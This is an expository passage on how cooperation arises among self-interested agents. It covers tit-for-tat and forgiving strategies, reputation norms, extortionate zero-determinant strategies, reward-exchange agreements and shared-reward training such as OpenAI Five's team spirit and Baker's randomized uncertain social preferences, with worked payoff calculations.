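Grim trigger is a strong deterrent to defection, but it works very badly for an agent that sometimes errs, because a single dropped message or misread move ends cooperation forever. Tit-for-tat is less extreme, but an accident still leaves two tit-for-tat players taking turns retaliating. The left half of the table shows this for a mistake by A in round two (C for cooperate, D for defect).

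| Round | Tit-for-tat: A | Tit-for-tat: B | Win-stay lose-shift: A | Win-stay lose-shift: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D (accident) | C | D (accident) | C |
| 3 | C | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | D | C | C |
| 6 | D | C | C | C |

Only another mistake can end the alternating retaliation, and it may either restore cooperation or lead both agents to defect steadily. If each agent's move goes wrong with the same small probability in every round, over a long match the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation. On average they earn no more than two agents that choose at random. Making mistakes rarer delays the decline but doesn't change this long-run average.

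Carrying on the feud isn't even in A's interest. When B defects in round three, A can retaliate and earn 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, or let the matter drop and earn 3 in every round. Forgiving is better whenever the continuation probability is above 1/3, which is the same condition under which tit-for-tat was supposed to work. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but that the equilibrium is not "subgame perfect", meaning that after some histories an agent would rather not do what its strategy prescribes. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem.

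Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and cooperates with some probability after a defection. Nowak gives that probability as 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit, so here it is 2/3. After an accident, two such agents go straight back to cooperating two times out of three, and each accident leads to only half a retaliation on average.

A forgiveness rate of 2/3 is the highest an agent can use without making defection profitable. A partner that defects saves 1 point now, but loses 3 points in the next round with a probability of one minus the forgiveness rate. At a rate of 2/3 the expected loss is exactly 1 point, so the partner neither gains nor loses by defecting. At this rate, an agent that always defects against generous tit-for-tat averages 3 points per round, the same as it would earn by cooperating, while the generous tit-for-tat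 agent averages 1/3 of a point.

That calculation also assumes the match will continue. If the two agents might not meet again, the punishment might never come, so the highest safe forgiveness rate falls to 1 − c/(wb). This is 63% when w = 0.9, 33% when w = 0.5, and zero when w = 1/3.

An agent that follows win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 4 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1, so it cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the previous round. In the right half of the table, the accident leads to one round of mutual defection. Each agent earns only 1 point in that round, so both switch back to cooperating.

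Win-stay lose-shift also helps prevent the drift towards unconditional cooperation. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 4 points, counts this as a win and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore score lower than win-stay lose-shift players and can't spread by drift the way they can among tit-for-tat players. But the strategy does poorly against an agent that always defects. It tries cooperating every other round and averages half a point, while the defector averages 2.5. In Nowak's summary of the field, tit-for-tat is good at getting cooperation started among defectors, and win-stay lose-shift is better at maintaining it afterwards.

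### Reputation

Many agents will meet a given partner only once. One of the sixteen agents on a shared computing budget might do another a favour and never need anything from it again. The helper can still benefit if the others find out, because under indirect reciprocity an agent decides how to treat a partner by looking at how that partner has treated others.

Nowak's condition has the same form as before, with the chance of meeting again replaced by q, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the other party is a defector. A cooperator earns 3 per round. A lone defector earns 1 if it is recognised, which happens with probability q, and 4 otherwise, so its average is 4 − 3q. Cooperating earns more if q is greater than 1/3, which is again cost divided by benefit. This threshold would be higher if reputations were inaccurate because of errors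 or false reports.

Agents also have to hear about a defection before they can respond to it. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which agents on a social network learn of a defection from the agents it affected, and may then defect against the culprit. As conditions in the model gradually change, the largest group that can sustain cooperation may drop suddenly from everybody to nobody. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that repetition is a rather brittle foundation for cooperation.

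A subtler difficulty is deciding what should count as bad behaviour. Suppose anyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation. B has exploited several agents, and A, knowing this, refuses to help B. A then gets a bad reputation too, so C refuses to help A, and C's reputation also suffers. Because punishing a defector damages the punisher's reputation, an agent that cares about its own reputation would do better to help everyone, including defectors, and then nobody is left to deter defection. Tewolde and colleagues call such agents second-order free riders, meaning that they don't exploit anyone but leave it to others to punish exploiters.

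So a workable rule has to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that the following rule emerged in an evolutionary model where both groups and individuals competed. The cells show the reputation an agent gets from its latest action.

| | Partner has a good reputation | Partner has a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | Good | Bad |
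| Agent refuses | Bad | Good |

An agent keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a known defector. An unconditional cooperator loses its good reputation the first time it helps one, so it no longer benefits from leaving punishment to others. A defector can regain its good reputation with a single correct action.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, which determines whom agents help, and an assessment rule, which updates reputations after each action. Stern-judging is one of the "leading eight" norms, which earlier researchers found bring cooperation close to 100% when everyone adopts them and also resist invasion.

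These rules need a lot of information. To judge A's refusal, C has to know that the other party was B and what B's reputation was at the time, which depends on whom B had refused and why. If C doesn't know B's reputation, A's justified refusal looks selfish. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much of this history a reputation system should include. More history helps to expose second-order free riders, but simpler rules, based only on what someone did and not on whom they did it to, seem to describe human behaviour better. Software agents could in principle keep complete records, if their owners were willing to share them.

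### Conditional strategies that aren't fair

An agent can also use conditional cooperation to take most of the gains for itself. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced a class of strategies called zero-determinant. A player using one of them can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies, called extortionate, guarantee that the player's surplus (its average score above the 1 point from mutual defection) is a chosen multiple of its partner's surplus.

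*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simple formula for extortioners that react only to their partner's last move. To get three times its partner's surplus in the game used here, such an extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never cooperates after its partner defects.

To check this, suppose that over a long match the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, in any pattern. The extortioner then cooperates in a fraction 0.6y. Each agent's surplus is 3 times the other's cooperation rate, minus its own. The extortioner's surplus is therefore 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y, and the partner's is 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y. The ratio is 3 for every y above zero, so the partner can't change it by timing its moves differently.

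The partner's surplus still rises with y. The partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round and earn 1.8, while the extortioner earns 3.4, more than either would get from mutual cooperation. By Wolfe and Plotkin's measure, the extortioner's degree of reciprocity is 0.6, well above the one third at which cooperating with it starts to benefit the partner. The extortioner is a conditional cooperator that rewards cooperation just enough. Tit-for-tat is the special case where the chosen multiple is 1.

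Other zero-determinant strategies are generous. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes strategies under which either both players get the full reward for mutual cooperation or the generous player falls further below it than its partner does. One example is to always return cooperation and forgive a quarter of defections. The table compares long-run average scores per round, with the named strategy's score first.

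| | Partner always cooperates | Partner cooperates half the time at random | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 3.4, 1.8 | 2.2, 1.4 | 1, 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Generous (forgives 25%) | 3, 3 | 1.88, 2.38 | 0.75, 1.75 |

The extortioner never scores less than its partner and the generous agent never scores more, yet generosity wins in a large population. Two extortioners get only 1 point each, because each waits for the other to cooperate, while two generous agents get 3 each. Extortioners therefore score less as they become more common. When Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 with the same cost and benefit as here, and allowed only zero-determinant strategies, the populations moved from extortion to generosity and stayed there.

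Whether a generous strategy can resist replacement depends on how generous it is. Stewart and Plotkin derive a condition for a strategy to resist replacement by any other when earnings only weakly affect who copies whom. In a population of 100 with these payoffs, a strategy that reacts only to the last move meets this condition if it forgives some defections but no more than about 28%. Tit-for-tat forgives too little, and generous tit-for-tat, at 67%, forgives too much. Win-stay lose-shift doesn't meet the corresponding condition either, although it is one of the more successful strategies in their simulations.

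Extortion does better when extortioners don't have to face one another. Hilbe and colleagues modelled two separate populations that evolve at different speeds, such as hosts and the microbes living in them. The slower population evolved to extort the faster one, and in one set of simulations it took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The faster population gave in because it adapted to whatever it faced. An agent with a fixed strategy would be in a similar position to the slower population if it met many partners that were still learning from their own rewards. Press and Dyson make the same point about a single pair of players, where one that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score will end up cooperating fully with an extortioner.

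A partner that understands the situation can also refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, until the extortioner reduces its demand. This makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy. In an experiment in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs. When the match was long and they knew that the opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of the extortioners finished with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. Participants may have seen no point in trying to change a machine's behavior by refusing to cooperate. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues instead for "unbending" strategies, which can bring about fairness when the extortioner is the one that has to adapt.

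An agent can sometimes be both a good partner and hard to exploit. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy a "partner" if it is generous and achieves mutual cooperation, and a "rival" if it never lets the other player come out ahead. Most classic strategies are one or the other, but they searched exhaustively through a large set of strategies and found some that are both. One of these, CAPRI, cooperates, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes its partner's defections, recovers from mutual defection, and defects in every other situation. It did very well in their evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions.

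## How does sharing rewards change what it pays to do?

When two agents meet once and nobody else hears about it, neither tit-for-tat nor reputation gives them a reason to cooperate. Sharing rewards can still give them one, because each agent receives part of the reward its cooperation brings the other.

Willis and colleagues call the simplest scheme reward exchange. Before play, all n agents sign a binding agreement to keep the same share, s, of whatever they earn and to divide the rest equally among the others. If agent i earns rᵢ in the game, it ends up with

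s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

The agreement changes only what each agent gains by cooperating. It doesn't create or destroy any points, and it doesn't oblige anyone to cooperate.

### How much an agent can keep

In the two-player game used so far, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 3. Under reward exchange the agent bears only s of that cost, because it would have had to hand over the rest of the point anyway. It also gets back 1 − s of its partner's 3 points. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

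3(1 − s) ≥ s,

which means s ≤ 3/4. The partner's move doesn't appear in this condition, so it holds against cooperators and defectors alike. The table gives A's final payoff.

| | No sharing | s = 0.75 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A defects | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At s = 0.75, A does equally well with either move. If both agents keep slightly less, cooperating is strictly better for A whatever B does. Willis and colleagues call 0.75 the game's symmetrical self-interest level, s*, which is the largest share agents can keep while cooperating is still every agent's best choice.

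For any two-player game of this kind, with cost c and benefit b, the level s* is b/(b + c). If holding back a job delays one researcher by an hour and saves the other ten hours, s* is 10/11, and each researcher would have to give up only about 9% of what their agent earns.

The level always lies between 1/n and 1. It can't exceed 1, because an agent can't keep more than all of its reward. At s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal share of the group's total, so each does best by making that total as large as possible. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma so that cooperating always raises the total, so cooperating is the best choice for everyone at s = 1/n, and it may already be the best choice at higher values of s. Two agents can therefore always keep at least half of their own rewards, while sixteen agents might, in the worst case, be able to keep only one sixteenth.

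A milder dilemma doesn't always have a higher s*. In the versions of chicken and the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues analysed, s* is 2/3, although an agent earns more by defecting only against some partners. Against those partners, cooperating still lowers the agent's own reward by 1 point and raises the partner's by only 2.

Researchers have measured the same gap between individual and group interests in other units. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates the fraction of the group's total that must be added to every player's payoff before the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. For the running game, that fraction is 1/2. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) scales the payoffs differently, and its definition gives 1/3. All three numbers mean that an agent must give its partner's points one third the weight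 of its own. One third is the cost divided by the benefit, the same ratio that set the continuation probability for grim trigger.

The measures differ in what they count as a solution. Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, because agents facing several good equilibria may fail to settle on the same one. They illustrate this with a three-player game in which the group does best when exactly two agents cooperate. With s = 3/5, all three best outcomes are equilibria, but the agents still have to work out which agent should defect.

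Apt and Schäfer also found games, including the tragedy of the commons, where no finite addition is enough. In these games, agents exchanging rewards would have to pool everything to reach the exact optimum. Each agent can take any amount within a continuous range. Near the group's best level, taking slightly more gives an agent a real gain and barely reduces the group's total reward, so any remaining self-interest is enough to make it take more. Exchanging only part of their rewards would still bring the agents closer to the optimum.

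### Larger groups and the choice of whom to pay

Willis and colleagues built two three-player versions of the running game. In both, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and creates 3 for others. In the symmetrical version, the other two agents split the 3 points. In the cyclical version, A's cooperation benefits only B, B's benefits only C, and C's benefits only A.

Under reward exchange, both games have a level of 3/5. At that level, an agent that gives up 1 point to cooperate loses only 3/5 of a point itself. It also holds a fifth of each other agent's reward, so it gets back a fifth of the 3 points they gain, which is also 3/5 of a point.

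In the cyclical game, though, half of the reward each agent gives away is wasted. For example, A gives B a share of A's reward, but B's actions don't affect that reward. The agents can do better by choosing who receives a share. A transfer matrix lists the shares, with one row for each agent's reward and one column for each recipient.

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
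| B's reward | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| C's reward | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each agent now gives part of its reward only to the agent whose cooperation it benefits from. C bears 3/4 of the loss from helping A and gets back a quarter of A's 3 points, so the threshold is 3/4, as with two players. Willis and colleagues call this the general self-interest level. It is the most that the agent keeping the smallest share can keep when the agents can choose any transfers.

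In the symmetrical game, agents can't all keep more than 3/5 of their own rewards without some of them losing by cooperating, however the rest is shared. If everyone kept 3/4, an agent's stakes in the others' rewards would add up to only 1/4 on average. Each of the others gains 1.5 points when the agent cooperates, so an agent with average stakes would get back 3/8 of a point but lose 3/4.

The difference grows with the size of the group. For 16 agents with the same cost and benefit, the formulas of Willis and colleagues give these retained shares:

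| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | Equal payments to all | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent in a ring | 17% | 75% |
| Mostly its near neighbours | 17% | 43% |
| Everyone equally | 17% | 17% |
| One central agent (whose own cooperation benefits all the rest) | 17% | 17% |

In the last case the central agent has to give every other agent a stake in its reward, so choosing the stakes carefully doesn't help. The 17% figure also depends on the assumption that an agent's cooperation creates 3 points in total, whatever the group's size, so each member gets less as the group grows. If cooperating instead gave 3 points to each of the other agents, s* would stay at 3/4 for any number of agents.

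For irregular games, Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. In a three-player game with no pattern to its payoffs, this raised the share that agents could keep from 36% to 49%. The method is slow for large groups because the number of possible outcomes doubles with each extra agent. A laptop solved another game in 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17.

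### Estimating the level when cooperation takes many actions

Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated s* by training agents, because it can't be calculated from a payoff table when cooperating means leaving apples on trees for thousands of steps. They first trained one agent alone to learn the basics, then added others until the group was complete, with each agent learning from its own reward. They then lowered the retained share in stages, training for 9,000 games at each stage. Their estimate of s* is the largest share at which the group's total reward is statistically no worse than the best total observed.

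Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test demanding. If agents abandon it once they share enough, cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

In the orchard game, Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents looked after the trees, but groups of five to seven stripped them. In a bigger group, each agent bears a smaller part of the damage. In another game, Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while an agent keeps a nearby river clean. The table shows the group's average total reward over five training runs.

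| Retained share | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. With seven agents, keeping 0.29 means counting another agent's apple at only 40% of one's own, and keeping 0.25 means counting it at half.

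The Clean Up estimate is less certain. The researchers rejected 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06 because they used a threshold of 0.1. The more usual threshold of 0.05 would have moved the estimate up a step.

Sharing rewards also allowed the agents to specialise. In one recorded run of Clean Up before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After sharing was introduced, one of them cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the other agents earned.

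A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma under the paper's definition. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent eventually gains by eating green, because it also benefits when others eat the new ones. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward. Yet selfish agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost nothing but red, because they had failed to learn that eating green would benefit them. A bad result among selfish learners therefore doesn't prove that their interests conflict.

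The estimates depend on the learning method as well as the game. The seven orchard agents never matched what one trained agent could harvest alone, so the "best" total is only the best these learners found. Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had previously played alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others to unlearn. In these groups, a share slightly above s* also led to cooperation, though more slowly.

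*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested reward exchange in nine games but did not try to estimate s* formally. The columns below show how much weight an agent's training gave to each of the other agents' rewards, relative to the agent's own reward.

| Average return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
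| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coins, a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1, and the other player loses 2. With a weight of one half on the other player's reward, taking the coin brings no net gain, and at that weight the players reached nearly their best score.

The best weight in Clean Up was also one half. With seven agents, this means each keeps 0.25 of its own reward, in line with the estimate by Willis and colleagues. Sharing everything gave a much lower return. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent earned it, as with the warehouse robots.

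In Gift Refinement, where tokens triple in number when one agent gives them to another, anything less than full sharing lowered the return. Guo and colleagues conclude that Harvest: Open also needs full sharing, but the margin is narrow. They looked for the smallest weight that gave 95% of the best return. That threshold was 399, and a weight of 0.75 gave 393.

### Combining sharing with repetition

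Agents that share too little to make cooperation dominant may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Willis and colleagues considered only matches of known length, where backward induction leaves s* unchanged. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies the earlier condition for grim trigger to a match in which another round is always possible.

Suppose A and B both keep a share s. When A cooperates, it bears s of the 1-point cost and gets back 1 − s of B's 3 points, so its net cost is s − 3(1 − s), or 4s − 3. When B cooperates, A keeps s of its own 3 extra points but receives 1 − s less from B, which has given up a point. A's net benefit is 3s − (1 − s), or 4s − 1. The continuation probability must be at least the cost divided by the benefit:

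w ≥ (4s − 3)/(4s − 1).

| Retained share | Net cost of cooperating | Net benefit from partner's cooperation | Continuation probability needed | Chance of tit-for-tat needed if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The last column shows the earlier case where A is unsure whether B plays tit-for-tat or always defect. If each agent hands over a tenth of its reward, A needs to be only 30% confident that B reciprocates, instead of 50%, for cooperation to be worthwhile. This may be the more valuable effect, because a small transfer reduces what an agent loses if it cooperates first and is wrong about its partner.

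Sharing rewards also lets agents be more forgiving. In a match that is almost certain to continue, the highest forgiveness rate that doesn't make defection profitable rises from 67% to 77% when each agent gives the other a tenth of its reward.

Biologists have found a similar effect. *Evolution of Cooperation* (Ale, Brown and Sullivan, 2013) combined reciprocity with kinship, modelled as a tendency for agents with the same strategy to meet. With reciprocity alone, tit-for-tat could persist but couldn't invade a population of defectors. A little of either mechanism greatly reduced how much of the other was needed for cooperation.

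Altruism and punishment don't always reinforce each other. Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, argues that altruism makes punishment less effective and so weakens the incentive to cooperate. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, also reject the common assumption that altruism and incentives never interfere with each other. The table shows a mild version of this problem, since an agent that keeps 0.9 of its own reward loses 2.6 points instead of 3 when its partner stops cooperating. Sharing still helps in this game because what an agent gives up by cooperating falls faster than the punishment does.

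### Why enough sharing removes the condition

Once both agents keep less than 3/4 of their own points, A does best by cooperating whatever B does. At s = 0.7, A gets 1.2 points by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting, so it would lose 0.2 points by punishing B. Reward sharing has then turned a selfish agent into an unconditional cooperator, and whether B can exploit it depends on whether the agents actually transfer points.

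Suppose A cooperates and B defects. Under a binding agreement with s = 0.7, B has to hand over 1.2 of its 4 points. It keeps 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so it has no reason to defect. If B defects anyway, A still ends up with more than it would get from mutual defection.

Now suppose that rewards were shared only during A's training, with s = 0.7, and no agreement is in force afterwards. A may well have learned the same behaviour, but B now keeps all 4 points and A gets nothing. Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' points, which amounts to s = 1/2. Those agents were in this position when they earned about a third as much as their selfish partners.

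Training with a retained share above s* would still give an agent a reason to withhold cooperation from defectors, though it might not learn to do so. Baker tries to solve the same problem differently, by varying the shares at random.

An agent still has to choose its partners carefully when agreements are binding, because committing alone leaves it worse off. If A gave B 30% of its reward and B gave nothing back, both would still do best to defect, and A would end up with 0.7 points and B with 1.3. So A should sign only if B does. If both sign, A can cooperate in every round without watching B's moves, as long as the agreed transfers arrive.

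### What a sharing agreement takes for granted

In this arithmetic, a point is worth the same to everyone. But an hour of computing time may be worth far more to a researcher with a deadline tomorrow than to one without, and the two would have to agree on an exchange rate before they could share rewards.

Unequal payoffs cause disagreements over how to share rewards, even when the rewards are measured in the same units. Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times as large, so mutual cooperation earns it 9 points and its partner 3. The richer player will defect if it keeps more than half of its reward. Its partner needs 1/18 of that reward as an incentive to cooperate. The remaining 4 points must go to someone other than the richer player, and if the partner gets them, both finish with 6.

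The richer player might reasonably object, although mutual defection would have left it with only 3. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a neutral party, which would distribute it only to players that cooperated. That could leave the two players with 8 and 4 without bringing back the incentive to defect.

Somebody also has to enforce the payments. Owners could sign legal contracts or use smart contracts, which are programs that pay out automatically when set conditions hold. An agreement to share rewards is simpler than one about conduct, because nobody has to define cooperation for every situation in advance. It needs only one decision, while agents that use gifts or trade shares in one another's rewards must keep deciding how much to give or trade.

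However, an agreement to share rewards works only if the parties can measure them. If A hid half of its earnings at s = 0.7, B would hold 15% of them instead of 30%. Each time B cooperated, it would gain 0.45 points and lose 0.7, and once it learned this from experience, it would start to defect.

Simulations usually avoid this difficulty by showing each learner the exact rewards of the others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed that information. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it observed and did, then used the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what it saw them doing. In Clean Up, and in a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever that lets others out of a room, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where the predictions were least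 accurate, agents that saw the true rewards produced more, though nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

The method depends on agents having the same reward function. When their rewards differ, an agent estimates what it would have earned in the other's place, which may be quite different from what the other earned. Mohamed and colleagues offer a way to train agents without access to private rewards, but such an estimate would be a weak basis for a contract, since the agent giving up reward could dispute it.

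Finally, the agents have to be willing to sign the agreement. They should be in the prisoner's dilemma, where two selfish agents get 1 point each without an agreement and 3 each with one. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to give way may be unwilling, because it expects to get 4 points by defecting and would get only 3 under an agreement. Willis and colleagues accept that no agreement in such a game can be rational for every belief an agent might hold.

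The size of the payment may matter as much. Willis and colleagues (2025) propose that fishing nations exchange part of their profits, so that each loses by overfishing and gains when stocks recover. If seven nations were in the same position as the seven orchard agents, each would have to hand over about two thirds of its profits and trust the other six to report theirs honestly.

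## Can shared-reward training teach agents when to cooperate?

In shared-reward training, agents share rewards only while they are learning. Training with a fixed amount of sharing can make agents cooperate, but it gives them little reason to check whether a partner cooperates in return. In 2020, Baker instead varied the amount of sharing at random and gave the agents only imprecise information about the amounts.

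### Fixed sharing

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents to maximise

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 gives its own and its partner's rewards equal weight. The experiment compared these two settings in a stag hunt, where hunting together earned each agent 2 points and foraging earned 1 point whatever the partner did. The payoff for hunting alone varied but was always the lowest.

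If a lone hunter loses 2 points, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt too. With α = 0.5, this threshold falls to 37.5%, because the agent also counts the harm of leaving its partner to hunt alone. Two agents that start out unsure of each other are therefore more likely to end up hunting together. Making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, because the selfish partner soon learned to join a reliable hunter. An owner who cares only about their own agent's score could therefore still gain by making it prosocial.

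Results in groups of five were mixed. Making one agent prosocial helped a great deal when the other four played only with that agent, but had little effect when all five played with one another. In another game, where the group's success depended on the member who made the least effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

The agents in these experiments couldn't have learned reciprocity, because they couldn't base a move on a partner's earlier moves. They didn't need reciprocity either, since no agent gains by abandoning a partner that is sure to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and they recommend considering conditional strategies there.

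*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agent saw only its own rewards, but it estimated its partner's welfare by applying its own value estimates to the partner's position. When it always gave weight to that estimate, it averaged 0.7 points against a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. The researchers then added a rule that made the agent defect for a while whenever its partner's moves were worse for the agent than expected. With this rule, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round. But the researchers wrote the rule themselves, so the result doesn't show that an agent would discover it.

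The best-known system trained with shared rewards is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 as a team of five characters. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called team spirit, τ, which gave each character a reward of

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × the team's average reward.

OpenAI raised the reward-sharing parameter τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, which reduced the share of its own reward that each character kept from 76% to 20%. The low value gave each character clearer feedback while it was learning to fight, and the high value later made it play for the whole team. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against the public.

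Team spirit solved a different problem from the one A and B face. The teams never changed during a game, and anything good for one team was bad for the other. A character always knew which characters were on its side, so it didn't have to work this out from their behaviour.

Training agents to maximize the group's total reward can make them less adaptable outside a fixed team. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests in which agents play a familiar game, most often with partners they have never met. Agents trained on the group's reward often coped less well with new social situations than agents trained on their individual rewards.

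### How random, uncertain sharing works

Baker's method is called randomized uncertain social preferences, or RUSP. It leaves the rules of the game alone but changes whose points count towards each agent's reward. Before every training game, a program does three things:

1. It divides the agents into random groups. Every possible list of group sizes is equally likely, including the one where each agent is alone. With two agents, this means that they form a pair in half of the games and are on their own in the other half.
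2. It gives each agent a set of weights. For each member of the agent's group, including the agent itself, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and then scales the numbers so that they add up to 1. If A draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for B, A's reward is 75% of its own points plus 25% of B's. B has separate weights, so A may give B's points more weight than B gives A's.
3. It shows each agent a noisy copy of everyone's weights, along with the amount of noise in each reading. The program chooses these amounts at random, up to a maximum called σ_max, and does so separately for each agent. A may therefore have a good idea of whether it is paired with B while B has almost none.

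For the test, Baker removed both the reward sharing and the noise. Each agent could see that only its own points counted. This was partly familiar to the agents, because their training had included games in which they were alone.

Unlike team spirit and fixed prosocial training, RUSP requires one agent to handle any reward-sharing relationship. The agent may gain from everything its partner earns in one game and from none of it in the next. Because it receives the reward-sharing weights as an input, the same agent can later play with no sharing at all.

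### Why not knowing who is a friend makes an agent respond to behaviour

Baker considers a learner whose partner always defects in half of its games and plays tit-for-tat in the other half. The learner will come to defect with the first kind of partner and cooperate with the second. Selfish agents that train together don't get this variety, because soon all of their partners defect. Sharing rewards at random restores the variety by giving some partners a reason to cooperate. Noise then gives an agent a reason to pay attention to which kind of partner it has.

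A calculation with the payoffs from Baker's experiment shows how this can work. (The calculation isn't from the paper.) Mutual cooperation pays 2 points each and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Cooperating therefore costs an agent 2 points and gives its partner 4. An agent that gives weight s to its own points and 1 − s to its partner's gains

4(1 − s) − 2s = 4 − 6s

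by cooperating for one round, so it should cooperate if s is at most 2/3.

Suppose B can read its weights clearly, while A's readings are too noisy to be useful. If B is on its own, it defects. If A and B are a pair, B cooperates whenever its weight on its own points is 2/3 or less, which happens three times out of four. A can use B's first move to work out whether they are a pair.

| What A has seen | Chance that A and B are a pair | A's expected weight on its own points | A's expected gain from cooperating |
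|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| B cooperated | 100% | 0.5 | +1 |
| B defected | 20% | 0.9 | −1.4 |

A does best to copy B because B's behaviour is the best evidence A has about its own interests. This holds even though A has no desire for revenge and no rule about fairness.

The table assumes that B ignores its influence on A. In a repeated game, a selfish B can do better by cooperating with an agent like A. It loses 2 points now, but if A copies the move and another round is 90% likely, B can expect 3.6 points in return. So even an agent that knows it is on its own has a reason to cooperate with a partner that might be uncertain. This is close to the reputation model by Kreps and colleagues.

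The same logic may explain why agents keep reciprocating in the test. Each agent then knows that it is selfish but can't see how much its partner knows, so the partner might still be the uncertain kind that responds to cooperation. Baker cites the model by Kreps and colleagues but doesn't establish that the trained agents work this way. The explanation does fit a later observation that, in most environments, agents generally did better in the test if they received accurate weights labelled as very uncertain.

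### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

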